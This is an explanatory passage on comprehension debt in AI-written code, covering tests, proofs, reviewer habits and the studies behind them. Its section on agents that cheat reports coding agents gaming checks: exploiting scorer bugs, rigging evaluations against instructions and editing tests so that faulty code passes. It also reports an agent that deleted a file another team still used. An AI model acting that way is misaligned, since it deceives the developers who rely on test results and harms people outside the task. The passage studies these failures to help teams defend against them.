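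These people often knew what they were putting off. One interviewee had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. They said that if the code works, you keep moving, and when you later want to restructure it, you have no way to begin. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt unable to stop. Lyu and colleagues therefore reserve "comprehension debt" for understanding that people knowingly defer. Osmani thinks it mostly builds up without anyone choosing it. Both can happen, but a team that knows which code it has skipped can at least list it and return to it.

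### What people report and what researchers have measured

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. The sources describe engineers who avoid code they no longer trust, newcomers who take longer to settle in, and ten-minute repairs that turn into four-hour investigations because nobody understands the system. Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how often each problem appears, because articles that people chose to write can't show how common a problem is. Many of the articles respond to Storey's original blog post, so they are not 76 independent observations.

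Vendor surveys add little to this. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports a survey in which debugging, comprehension and maintenance had replaced writing code as the main bottleneck. Undo, which commissioned the survey, works on AI tools for finding the causes of software failures, so this result is good for its business.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether novices who built an app with AI could later repair it without AI. The 78 participants had up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing courses. One group worked by hand, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third had to explain Claude's code to a second AI model before adding it. Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and broke each app so that it no longer waited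 for the database to reply, which made newly added courses vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code and 31% of those who had written it by hand.

Explaining the code raised the average building time from 48.2 to 64.6 minutes, or roughly 43 extra minutes for each additional person who managed the repair. But the conditions favoured explanation. Participants made the repair immediately, while their memories were fresh, and without AI, which developers seldom have to do. The AI had also asked them how their code handled data updates, which was close to the part that Sankaranarayanan later broke.

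A larger experiment found no clear harm from AI assistance, but it measured how easily developers could extend code that others had written. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked developers to add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended the results without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. Neither the time the second group took nor the quality of their code differed significantly between AI-assisted and other code. This suggests that AI-assisted code was about as easy as other code for a newcomer to work on. But because everyone in the second group was new to the code, the experiment couldn't show what a team loses when its own members never learn it. The study also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

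### When reading now saves time later

Nobody has yet followed teams for years to see what unread code costs them, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an approver could understand a change by spending r hours on it before the merge. There is a probability p that someone will need this knowledge later and, without it, would spend L hours rebuilding it. Only a share k of today's understanding will survive until then, because people forget things and leave. Reading may also reveal a fault in time. If it lowers the probability of a harmful failure by q, and that failure would cost the equivalent of D hours, it prevents expected damage of qD. Reading saves time overall when

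kpL + qD > r.

In an invented example, reading takes one hour (r = 1), rebuilding the knowledge would take four (L = 4), and half of today's understanding survives (k = 0.5). Reading also lowers the probability of a 40-hour problem by one percentage point, so qD = 0.4. The condition becomes 2p + 0.4 > 1, so reading saves time on average when p exceeds 0.3. The table shows how many hours reading saves or loses on average for other values of k and p.

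| Share of understanding that survives | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Reading pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| k = 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 | 0.3 |
| k = 0.75 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.2 |

If less than 15% of the understanding survives, reading doesn't pay on these figures even when someone is certain to need the knowledge.

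The value of k falls over time. For *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how well they still knew a file they had worked on. They compared the answers with a classic forgetting curve, R = e^(−t/s), where R is the share still remembered after t days and s is memory strength. The curve fitted only some of the developers. Where it fits, an approver who retains half of their understanding after three months retains a quarter after six, and the break-even probability doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Developers who had edited a file more often, or had written more of it, rated themselves more familiar with it. Tracking other people's changes to the file made no apparent difference, which is discouraging for approvers who only read the code.

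*Will It Survive?* (2026) offers some evidence about p. It follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests and finds that people and agents didn't modify agent-written lines sooner than human-written ones. With every pull request weighted equally, they modified them somewhat later. So a team has no good reason to treat code as disposable just because an agent wrote it. A file's size and recent history predicted changes better than the wording of the code did, so a team could use them to estimate p. The estimate would be rough, because people sometimes need to understand code during an outage without changing it, and sometimes change a line without understanding the rest.

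Potential damage can outweigh all of this. If reading the payment retry had a 5% chance of exposing the double charge, and tracing and refunding the payments would otherwise take 40 hours, reading would save an expected two hours (qD). An hour of reading would then be worthwhile even if nobody opened the function again. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly argues that a team can use AI heavily and still have little debt, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a lot.

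The calculation also favours writing down reasons. A note on where the one-second pause came from might take six minutes to write (r = 0.1), and k is close to 1 because the written explanation remains available. If working out the answer later would take four hours, the note saves time on average when p exceeds 0.025, even if it prevents no damage. People still skip such notes. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes an evening when she made more than 20 commits with AI's help while working on a tool for recording decisions, and recorded none of her own. A check the next day showed that one of those decisions contradicted the project's written design, so a new colleague reading that document would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

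The calculation understates the value of reading because it treats each change separately. A developer who hasn't understood the last ten changes to the payment code will probably take longer to understand the eleventh.

### Can agents carry the debt?

Osmani warns that people will have to do the work of understanding code sooner or later. The calculation gives no reason to think this is always true. If the shop deletes a page before anyone needs to understand its code, nobody ever has to do that work, so in this respect merging unread code is more like going without insurance than taking out a loan.

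Agents strengthen the objection. If an agent explains the retry to a maintainer, L might fall from four hours to one. With the other figures unchanged, an hour of reading could then save at most 0.9 hours (0.5 + 0.4), so it would always take more time than it saved. The maintainer may not need the explanation if the agent can find and fix the fault alone. The team could also delete the code and regenerate it from a specification, as Kindel suggests. Haldar thinks this already works for some kinds of app. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees expects teams to do this more widely, keeping the specifications, tests and constraints and having an AI rebuild the program with the newest libraries.

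But an agent that saves the maintainer time can also save the approver time. Suppose its explanation cuts the approver's reading to 0.25 hours, and the approver still catches the same faults. Reading then prevents an expected 0.4 hours of damage, more than the time it takes, so it is worthwhile even if p is zero. Quick explanations from an agent therefore don't settle whether to read the code before or after the merge.

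One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said that when people can't understand the code, they give the bug to an AI to fix, then run the tests to check that everything else still works. The researchers conclude that such repairs "bypassed rather than repaid" the debt and increased dependence on AI. The team understands the program no better than before, and the next repair will need an agent too. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the study. More respondents, 67.1%, rated regenerating the code effective. The respondents build such agents, so they are unlikely to be prejudiced against them. The researchers inferred the greater dependence from their interviews and didn't measure whether teams became less able to work without AI.

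Dependence matters most when the agent can't do the job. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a test of agents that must repeatedly extend their own code, cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents worked through a chain of 98 milestones. Agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's would perform, but the drop is still reason enough to test an agent on a long series of changes before relying on it for maintenance.

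Even a better agent can't read what nobody wrote down. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a developer can ask a colleague why the code is the way it is, but a model can't. If the provider's engineers told the shop over the phone to use the one-second pause, an agent that rebuilds the payment code from a specification that omits it may choose a different pause. Agents can therefore make up for a lot of cognitive debt, but only if people have kept intent debt low. The team also has to accept model updates it doesn't control, like the one that disrupted Yegge's Gas Town.

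People still do most of the visible maintenance of agent-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) counts 2,070 commits that modified such code and attributes 87.7% of them to people, or 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's. Some of these people probably used agents without recording it, so the share of unaided human work is lower. But teams that plan to leave all maintenance to agents can't yet cite these data as a precedent.

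Depending on an agent isn't necessarily worse than other kinds of dependence. The shop already depends on a payment provider whose code it can't read. Whether the dependence is acceptable depends on what happens if the agent fails. For example, the shop can let an agent maintain a weekly sales report if the report's goals are on record, someone would notice a wrong figure before acting on it, and the staff could manage without the report for a few days while a person or another agent found the fault. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review also accept a shallower understanding of short-lived code.

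The payment function is different because customers can lose money while the shop waits, and a bad repair could charge more of them twice. Storey suggests in a blog post that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before releasing it. For the payment function, this is a small burden compared with learning the code during an outage, which most of Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted AI users failed to do within half an hour. For the sales report, it would probably take more time than it saved.

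## Can passing tests stand in for human understanding?

The shop could test the payment function more thoroughly instead of asking somebody to understand it fully. Tests are easy to rerun, and several of the developers who merge code without reading it already rely on tests instead. Whether the shop can do the same depends on what a passing test shows.

### What a pass shows

A passing test means that the code produced the expected result for the given input under the test's conditions. It is not direct evidence about other inputs, and if the person or agent who wrote the test expected the wrong result, code that produces that result will pass.

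Neither of the shop's two new tests tries a provider that takes the money and then fails to reply. A test for that case could be very short:

```python
def test_lost_reply():
    provider.lose_next_reply()  # charges the card, then times out
    charge(order)
    assert provider.times_charged(order) == 1
```

The agent's function fails this test because the fake provider records two charges. Anyone who knows that replies can go missing could write the test in a few minutes, but someone who doesn't know has no reason to. A hundred more tests with different cards and amounts wouldn't expose the double charge. Writing the test requires somebody to understand the consequences first. Once it exists, though, it protects the shop from later maintainers who lack that understanding, because it will fail if they bring back the double charge.

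Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. The shop's two tests run every line of the retry function, so its coverage is 100%. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. Code that doesn't first convert a numeric password to text will fail. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 AI-written patches without the conversion passed.

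### How many faulty changes get through

Suppose that 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, that the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones, and that sound changes always pass. Out of 1,000 changes, the 800 sound ones pass. The tests stop 160 of the 200 faulty changes and let 40 through, so 40 of the 840 passing changes, or 4.8%, are faulty.

Now suppose the agent also wrote the tests and misunderstood the request in the same way both times, so the tests catch only 40% of the faulty changes. They let 120 through, and 13% of the 920 passing changes are faulty. In general, if a share f of changes is faulty and the tests catch a share c of those, the faulty share of passing changes is

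f(1 − c) / (1 − fc).

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table shows the result for some other values.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Faulty share of passing changes if tests catch 80% | If tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

A good agent with weak tests can do better than a poor agent with strong ones (3.1% against 4.8%). An approver who sees only that the tests passed usually doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes or how many of them the tests catch. The pass rate can also mislead, because the agent looks more reliable when its tests are worse. In the 20% row, 84% of changes pass the strong tests and 92% pass the weak ones.

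### What tests miss in practice

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and the fix is scored by running hidden tests, taken mostly from the original human fix.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers said they would merge only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided every merge rate by this human baseline, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. On this scale, the merge rates for AI-written changes were about 24 percentage points below the agents' test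 scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some of them for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections don't mean that half were faulty. The agents also had only one attempt at each task, while a human contributor can usually revise after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

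Yu and colleagues looked for faults more directly by writing stronger tests for the same benchmark. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. About one in five of these (2,184) failed the new ones. That rate is higher than the 13% in the shop's bad case, but the developers who wrote the original tests were only trying to confirm one particular fix, not to catch every mistake another author might make.

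Tests can also pass without checking what the pull request promises. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents claimed would make software faster. They re-ran 30 merged changes that had come with new or edited tests. In 28 cases they could also run those tests on the old code, and in 17 of the 28 the tests passed. This is partly to be expected, because a test that checks a program's answers should pass both before and after a speed-up, but such a test is no evidence that the program got faster. Only two of the 30 changes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

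In one project, an agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took the old code about 41 microseconds, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed. Of the 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Qi and colleagues chose changes that were easy to run in isolation, which tend to be small, so the share of disappointing changes may be lower elsewhere.

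For a repair or a new feature, an approver can ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The shop's retry meets this standard because the old function gave up after the first timeout, so it would have failed the test in which the second call succeeds. Such a test can show that a change does something useful without ruling out that it also does harm.

Reviewers also care about requirements that nobody has turned into a test. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took such requirements from real review comments, for instance that an error message should name the unsupported data type, or that a change must not break programs written for the previous version. It built 303 repair tasks around them, each with one set of tests for the repair and another for the requirement. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first set, and 221 of those (34%) failed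 the second, even though the agents had been told about the requirement. The best model, GPT-5.5, broke the requirement in 30% of its passing repairs when it was told about it and in 45% when it wasn't.

He and colleagues chose tasks in which a plausible repair could break the requirement, so ordinary changes probably break such requirements less often. Their method also supports testing in one respect, because software could check each requirement automatically once a reviewer had put it into words. The difficulty was knowing what to require, which is also why nobody at the shop wrote the test for a lost reply.

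### When the test is wrong

Real tests sometimes reject sound changes. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a fix to a Django form that crashes when someone submits an absurdly large year. The hidden test passes only if the result is exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the task description, so a developer could stop the crash in a reasonable way and still fail.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to look for tests that are too strict. In a trial on tasks with known answers, the models flagged 89% of those that people had already found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set. After another step loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed.

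Some of those patches may still have been wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed, which suggests that loosening lets some bad patches through. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* supports the broader finding. Its audit, which used AI agents and experienced engineers, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken because their tests were too strict or too weak, or their instructions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

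A team's own tests may fit its code better than a benchmark's tests fit an unfamiliar patch. But like a benchmark's tests, they often come from a pull request whose author wanted to confirm one solution. If 800 of 1,000 changes are sound and the team's tests also reject 10% of those, they block 80 sound changes along with 160 of the 200 faulty ones, and a third of all failures are false alarms.

When a test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong, and someone who understands neither can't tell which. The team could let the agent decide, but it may rewrite good code to satisfy a bad test or change a good test to accept bad code, and the test would pass either way. Updating an expected result is often legitimate, since a deliberate change in behaviour makes the old expectation wrong. Of the changes Qi and colleagues studied that touched tests, 30% adapted existing ones, and many of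 these adaptations simply regenerated stored outputs to match the new code. An approver who skips the code should at least read any change to what the tests expect.

### Agents that cheat on checks

An agent may also try to pass the tests without writing code that works. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the task. When METR asked about this, the models identified it as something users didn't want. In *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, an experiment with models from the same period, agents given an impossible sorting task often rigged the evaluation, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

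Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name is a poor guide to the risk, since Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of Neon and it cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate.

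Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. These rates are therefore not the share of pull requests with rigged tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent would have passed a test that measured free space, and the test would not have detected the damage.

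User reports are an even worse guide to how common rigged tests are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, and an AI classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people can't report tampering they never noticed.

Cheating matters more for a team that has stopped reading code. In the earlier calculation, the tests caught at least 40% of faulty changes, but they may catch none if the agent has disabled the check or written code that works only for the test's inputs. The team can make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't see or edit them, as McCarthy's team at StrongDM does. It can also have a person approve every deleted or weakened test. Neither precaution requires anyone to read the rest of the code.

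### The case for tests

The weaknesses of tests have to be weighed against those of human readers. Many reviewers say they rely on tests, and the alternative is to rely on a person who gets tired, skims and forgets. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people missed a third of the errors planted in short pieces of unfamiliar code, even though they knew errors were there. When the plausible rewrite of Trail of Bits' tool eliminated the tool's output, the existing tests failed, even though the maintainer found the explanation convincing.

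Tests also run on every later change, even after the approver has forgotten the code or left the company. Someone who carefully reads the payment code in March won't reread all of it each time a colleague edits a neighbouring file. A suite of a thousand tests can also check more small expectations than anyone could hold in mind while reading.

The best evidence for this case comes from the study that found so many weak tests. Qi and colleagues generated additional tests for their 30 merged changes and compared the results of the old and new code. In 14 of the 30, the tests exposed a change in behaviour that the pull request hadn't mentioned. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different answer on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One change made a search faster, but the search could no longer find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. Another change,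 to a program that limits how many requests each client may send, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

People had merged all of these changes. A reader might have found the second fault by considering what happens with 1,025 clients, but a generated test can expose it just by running the code with that many. Nobody had to write down the right answer in advance, because the old code supplied it. As with translated programs, comparing new code with old works only where the behaviour is supposed to stay the same, so it would not have helped with the retry.

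Even then, somebody had to interpret the results. The old and new code behaved differently in 24 of the 30 cases, and in ten of these the difference was either intended or harmless. A team can only tell these ten from the other 14 if it knows what each change is for. But tests can find the differences and leave people to decide only whether each one matters, which takes much less work than searching the code for them.

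### Stronger evidence than the agent's own tests

If the main problem is that an agent's tests share its misunderstanding, the obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests from the request, without looking at the code. In the earlier example, if this raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 80%, the share of passing changes that are faulty would fall from 13% to 4.8%.

A second author doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two sets of tests each catch 40% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, together they catch 64%, and 8.3% of passing changes are faulty. If both miss the same faults, 13% of passing changes are still faulty. Two sessions of the same model, both working from the request to "stop slow replies from ruining checkouts", might well make the same assumption about timeouts. So might two people who have never worked with payments. A tester who starts from the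 provider's documentation, or from a list of past payment failures, is more likely to think of something the agent missed.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If they still pass, they have failed to notice the change. On the shop's retry, the results would be embarrassing:

| Change to the retry function | Do the shop's two tests notice? |
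|---|---|
| Try once instead of three times | Yes |
| Try twice instead of three times | No |
| Remove the pauses between attempts | No |
| Retry after any error, including a declined card | No |
| Return normally after the last failure instead of reporting it | Yes |

The tests therefore don't check how many times the shop tries, how long it waits or which failures it retries. An approver can learn this from the table without reading the function, and then decide whether those choices matter. But changing existing lines in this way would not reveal the double charge, because a missing idempotency key causes it.

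Yu and colleagues used a version of this method to find many subtler faults. They started with a correct fix, asked a language model to write plausible but wrong variations that passed the existing tests, and then generated tests to catch them. If the shop had a correct payment function, the model could delete its idempotency key and find that every test still passed. But someone would first need to know what a correct payment function looks like.

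A staged release gathers evidence from real use. The shop sends a small share of its customers to the new code, then extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal failures nobody imagined and limits how many people they affect, but rare failures may not happen during the trial. If one checkout in 2,000 loses the provider's reply after a successful charge, there is about a 61% chance (0.9995^1000) that no reply goes missing in a trial of 1,000 checkouts.

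If one does go missing, the shop still has to notice the double charge. The developer who asked for the retry would probably watch the number of failed checkouts, which should fall, so the change would look like a success. Comparing the number of charges and orders would reveal the fault, but only someone who suspected double charging would think to do that. The trial would also charge real customers twice before anyone noticed.

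### What a proof leaves to people

A machine-checked proof gives much stronger assurance than any number of tests. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. If the proof is valid, the code meets the specification for every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to test. The approver doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it, but they must trust the checker.

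The approver still has to understand the specification. Suppose an agent writes a function to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output is sorted. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each.

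The same problem arises with payments. The statement "If the function returns normally, the customer has paid" is true of code that charges twice, so the shop also needs "No customer pays more than once for an order." That second statement alone would allow code that never charges anyone. Even the two together aren't enough, because a proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code. If the specification assumes that a timeout means the provider took no money, the checker will accept a valid proof that the agent's retry charges each customer at most once, but customers can still pay twice if the provider did take the money.

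If the specification instead allows for a reply getting lost after a successful charge, the agent's code can't be proved correct, and trying to prove it would probably reveal the fault. So the shop's safety would still depend on somebody knowing how payments fail. That person could work from a few sentences about charges and replies, without reading any Python.

This could save a lot of work on a large program. A specification of a few dozen lines may be enough for thousands of lines of code, and it stays the same when an agent rewrites the code to run faster. It saves little work for the retry, whose specification would be about as long as the function, or wherever people can't state exactly what they want, such as in page design.

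### What each kind of evidence covers

These methods can tell an approver a good deal about some levels of understanding and almost nothing about others.

| Evidence | Behaviour | Mechanism | Rationale | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | Inputs the agent tried, as it understood the request | Little | None | Those the agent thought of |
| Independent tests | Inputs the tester tried, as the tester understood the request | Little | None | Those the tester thought of |
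| Mutation testing | Which behaviour the tests leave unchecked | Which parts of the code the tests depend on | None | Gaps in the tests for known risks |
| Staged release | Real use during the trial | None | None | Those that happen and that somebody notices |
| Machine-checked proof | Every input the specification covers | Proved to meet the specification, even if nobody can explain it | None | Those in the specification, under its assumptions |

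Passing tests are strongest as evidence of what code does, and a team with good independent tests often has better evidence of this than a colleague who has read the code once. Strong evidence of behaviour also gives the approver less need to understand how the code works. If a proof guarantees a sorting function's output, the approver may not need to know how the function produces it, though a maintainer who has to change the function still may.

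None of the methods shows why the code was written the way it was. A test can fail when somebody shortens the one-second pause, but the maintainer who sees the failure still won't know why the pause was set to one second.

How well each method covers consequences depends heavily on what people thought to test, measure or specify. The shop's approver could therefore rely on the tests to check the loop and spend the time asking a payments specialist how a charge can go wrong, then check that each answer has a test. The lost reply would probably be one of the first problems the specialist mentioned, and the agent could write the missing test in seconds.

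## Do reviewers scrutinise the agent-written code they approve?

If tests check the loop, the shop's approver has more time to think about how a payment can fail, but may just move on to the next pull request instead. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. Records of what they do are less encouraging, but can be interpreted in more than one way.

### What reviewers say they do

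Rahman and colleagues asked the 239 practitioners they surveyed what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 28.5% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. About half gave the same answer for both kinds of change.

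Respondents also said they would tolerate less doubt about AI-written code. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. The share who would approve the change and write down their doubt was 19.8% for human-written code and 5.5% for AI-written code. A reviewer who works this way would not approve the shop's retry just because its tests pass, and might think of the lost reply while going through the critical cases.

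Other answers in the survey suggest that reviewers check AI-written changes differently, but not more. Respondents used about three methods to verify difficult logic, whether a person or an AI had written it. For AI-written code, more of them ran or inspected the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written code) or rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5%, compared with 11.1%). But fewer simulated the code in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4%), which is odd if they rely more on their own reasoning. They also ranked working out a change's intent from its description lower among the tasks that take up their review time when the code was AI-written, although they can't learn the rationale from tests.

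*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
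| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop is for refactoring, where the submitter promises that behaviour will stay the same. Reviewers have good reason to doubt this, because Qi and colleagues found unmentioned changes in behaviour in almost half of the merged speed-ups they tested. The figure for new tests is more worrying, because most respondents would accept AI-written tests without an explanation, and the team may then rely on those tests to check later changes.

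The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerate the differences. The question about AI-written changes always came second, and it asked about additional human explanation, while the first asked only about additional explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Answering the two back to back may also have encouraged people to draw a contrast they don't draw at work.

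Even people who review code carefully can be careless about other approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Such an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the pull request. These are also self-reports, but people have little reason to invent an unflattering habit.

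### Approvals and comments over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories. They ordered the reviews by how much experience each reviewer had with agents' work at the time, then compared the first tenth with the last. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

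The approval figures differ from the share of pull requests that were accepted, because a pull request can receive several reviews and some reviews only comment. Splitting each reviewer's history into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that people who keep seeing acceptable changes gradually stop checking carefully. To test whether reviewers had become more lenient overall, they also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agent-written changes less often than human-written ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agent-written changes about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones, whose approval rate had fallen to 29.1%.

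General leniency therefore doesn't explain the rise. But the comparison uses monthly averages for two groups of reviewers that only partly overlap, and too few people had enough reviews to make the comparison within individuals. The human-written changes may also have become harder to approve. If developers gave more of their routine work to agents, a larger share of the changes they still wrote by hand would have been difficult.

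Better agents could account for some of the rise in approvals. Companies updated all four of the study's main agents during 2025, and a reviewer whose standards never changed would approve more of a better agent's work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that the typical pull request stayed about the same size, but a change can improve without getting shorter. In their data, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. However, reviewers who also request changes may learn to give an agent clearer instructions, so the code they see could improve as they gain experience.

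The drop in comments doesn't settle the question either, because reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve. If approving reviews contained no inline comments, the other 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth would have averaged 1.4 comments each (1.01 / 0.721). At that rate, the last tenth, in which 57.6% of reviews did not approve, would average 0.81 comments per review. The observed average was 0.79, so the rise in approvals could explain nearly all of the drop without anyone reading less carefully. If approving reviews averaged half a comment each, the rise would explain about half of the drop.

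Reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of this time was probably spent waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read for longer. To distinguish habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed early and late in the period.

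### Pull requests with no visible human review

Many agent-written pull requests from 2025 show no sign of a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them from the same collection that Yu and colleagues used. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and only AI reviewers for another 22.7%. People visibly took part in reviewing the other 15.9%.

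The low overall figure depends heavily on which repositories the agents were working in, and it doesn't mean that projects neglected agents' work in particular. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agent-written ones. The figure also covers only 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes without human review had fallen sharply by early 2026.

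In the repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, about 26% of people's comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test may or may not have read the code carefully. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "LGTM" and "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism, because they couldn't reliably separate the two. Even the 15.9% may therefore include pull requests that nobody examined closely.

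Some of the pull requests without a recorded review may still have had careful readers. A maintainer can read every line in a browser and merge the change without comment. A requester can study the code on their own computer before the pull request exists, and two colleagues can discuss it in person. Duma and colleagues could not identify such pull requests, so they counted them as unreviewed.

### Does an AI label change how people review?

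If reviewers are stricter with AI-written code, telling them that an AI wrote it should change what they do. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, and the researchers had planted faults in it. Some sections carried a comment attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a section with this label and others saw the same section without it, so any difference came from the label, not the code.

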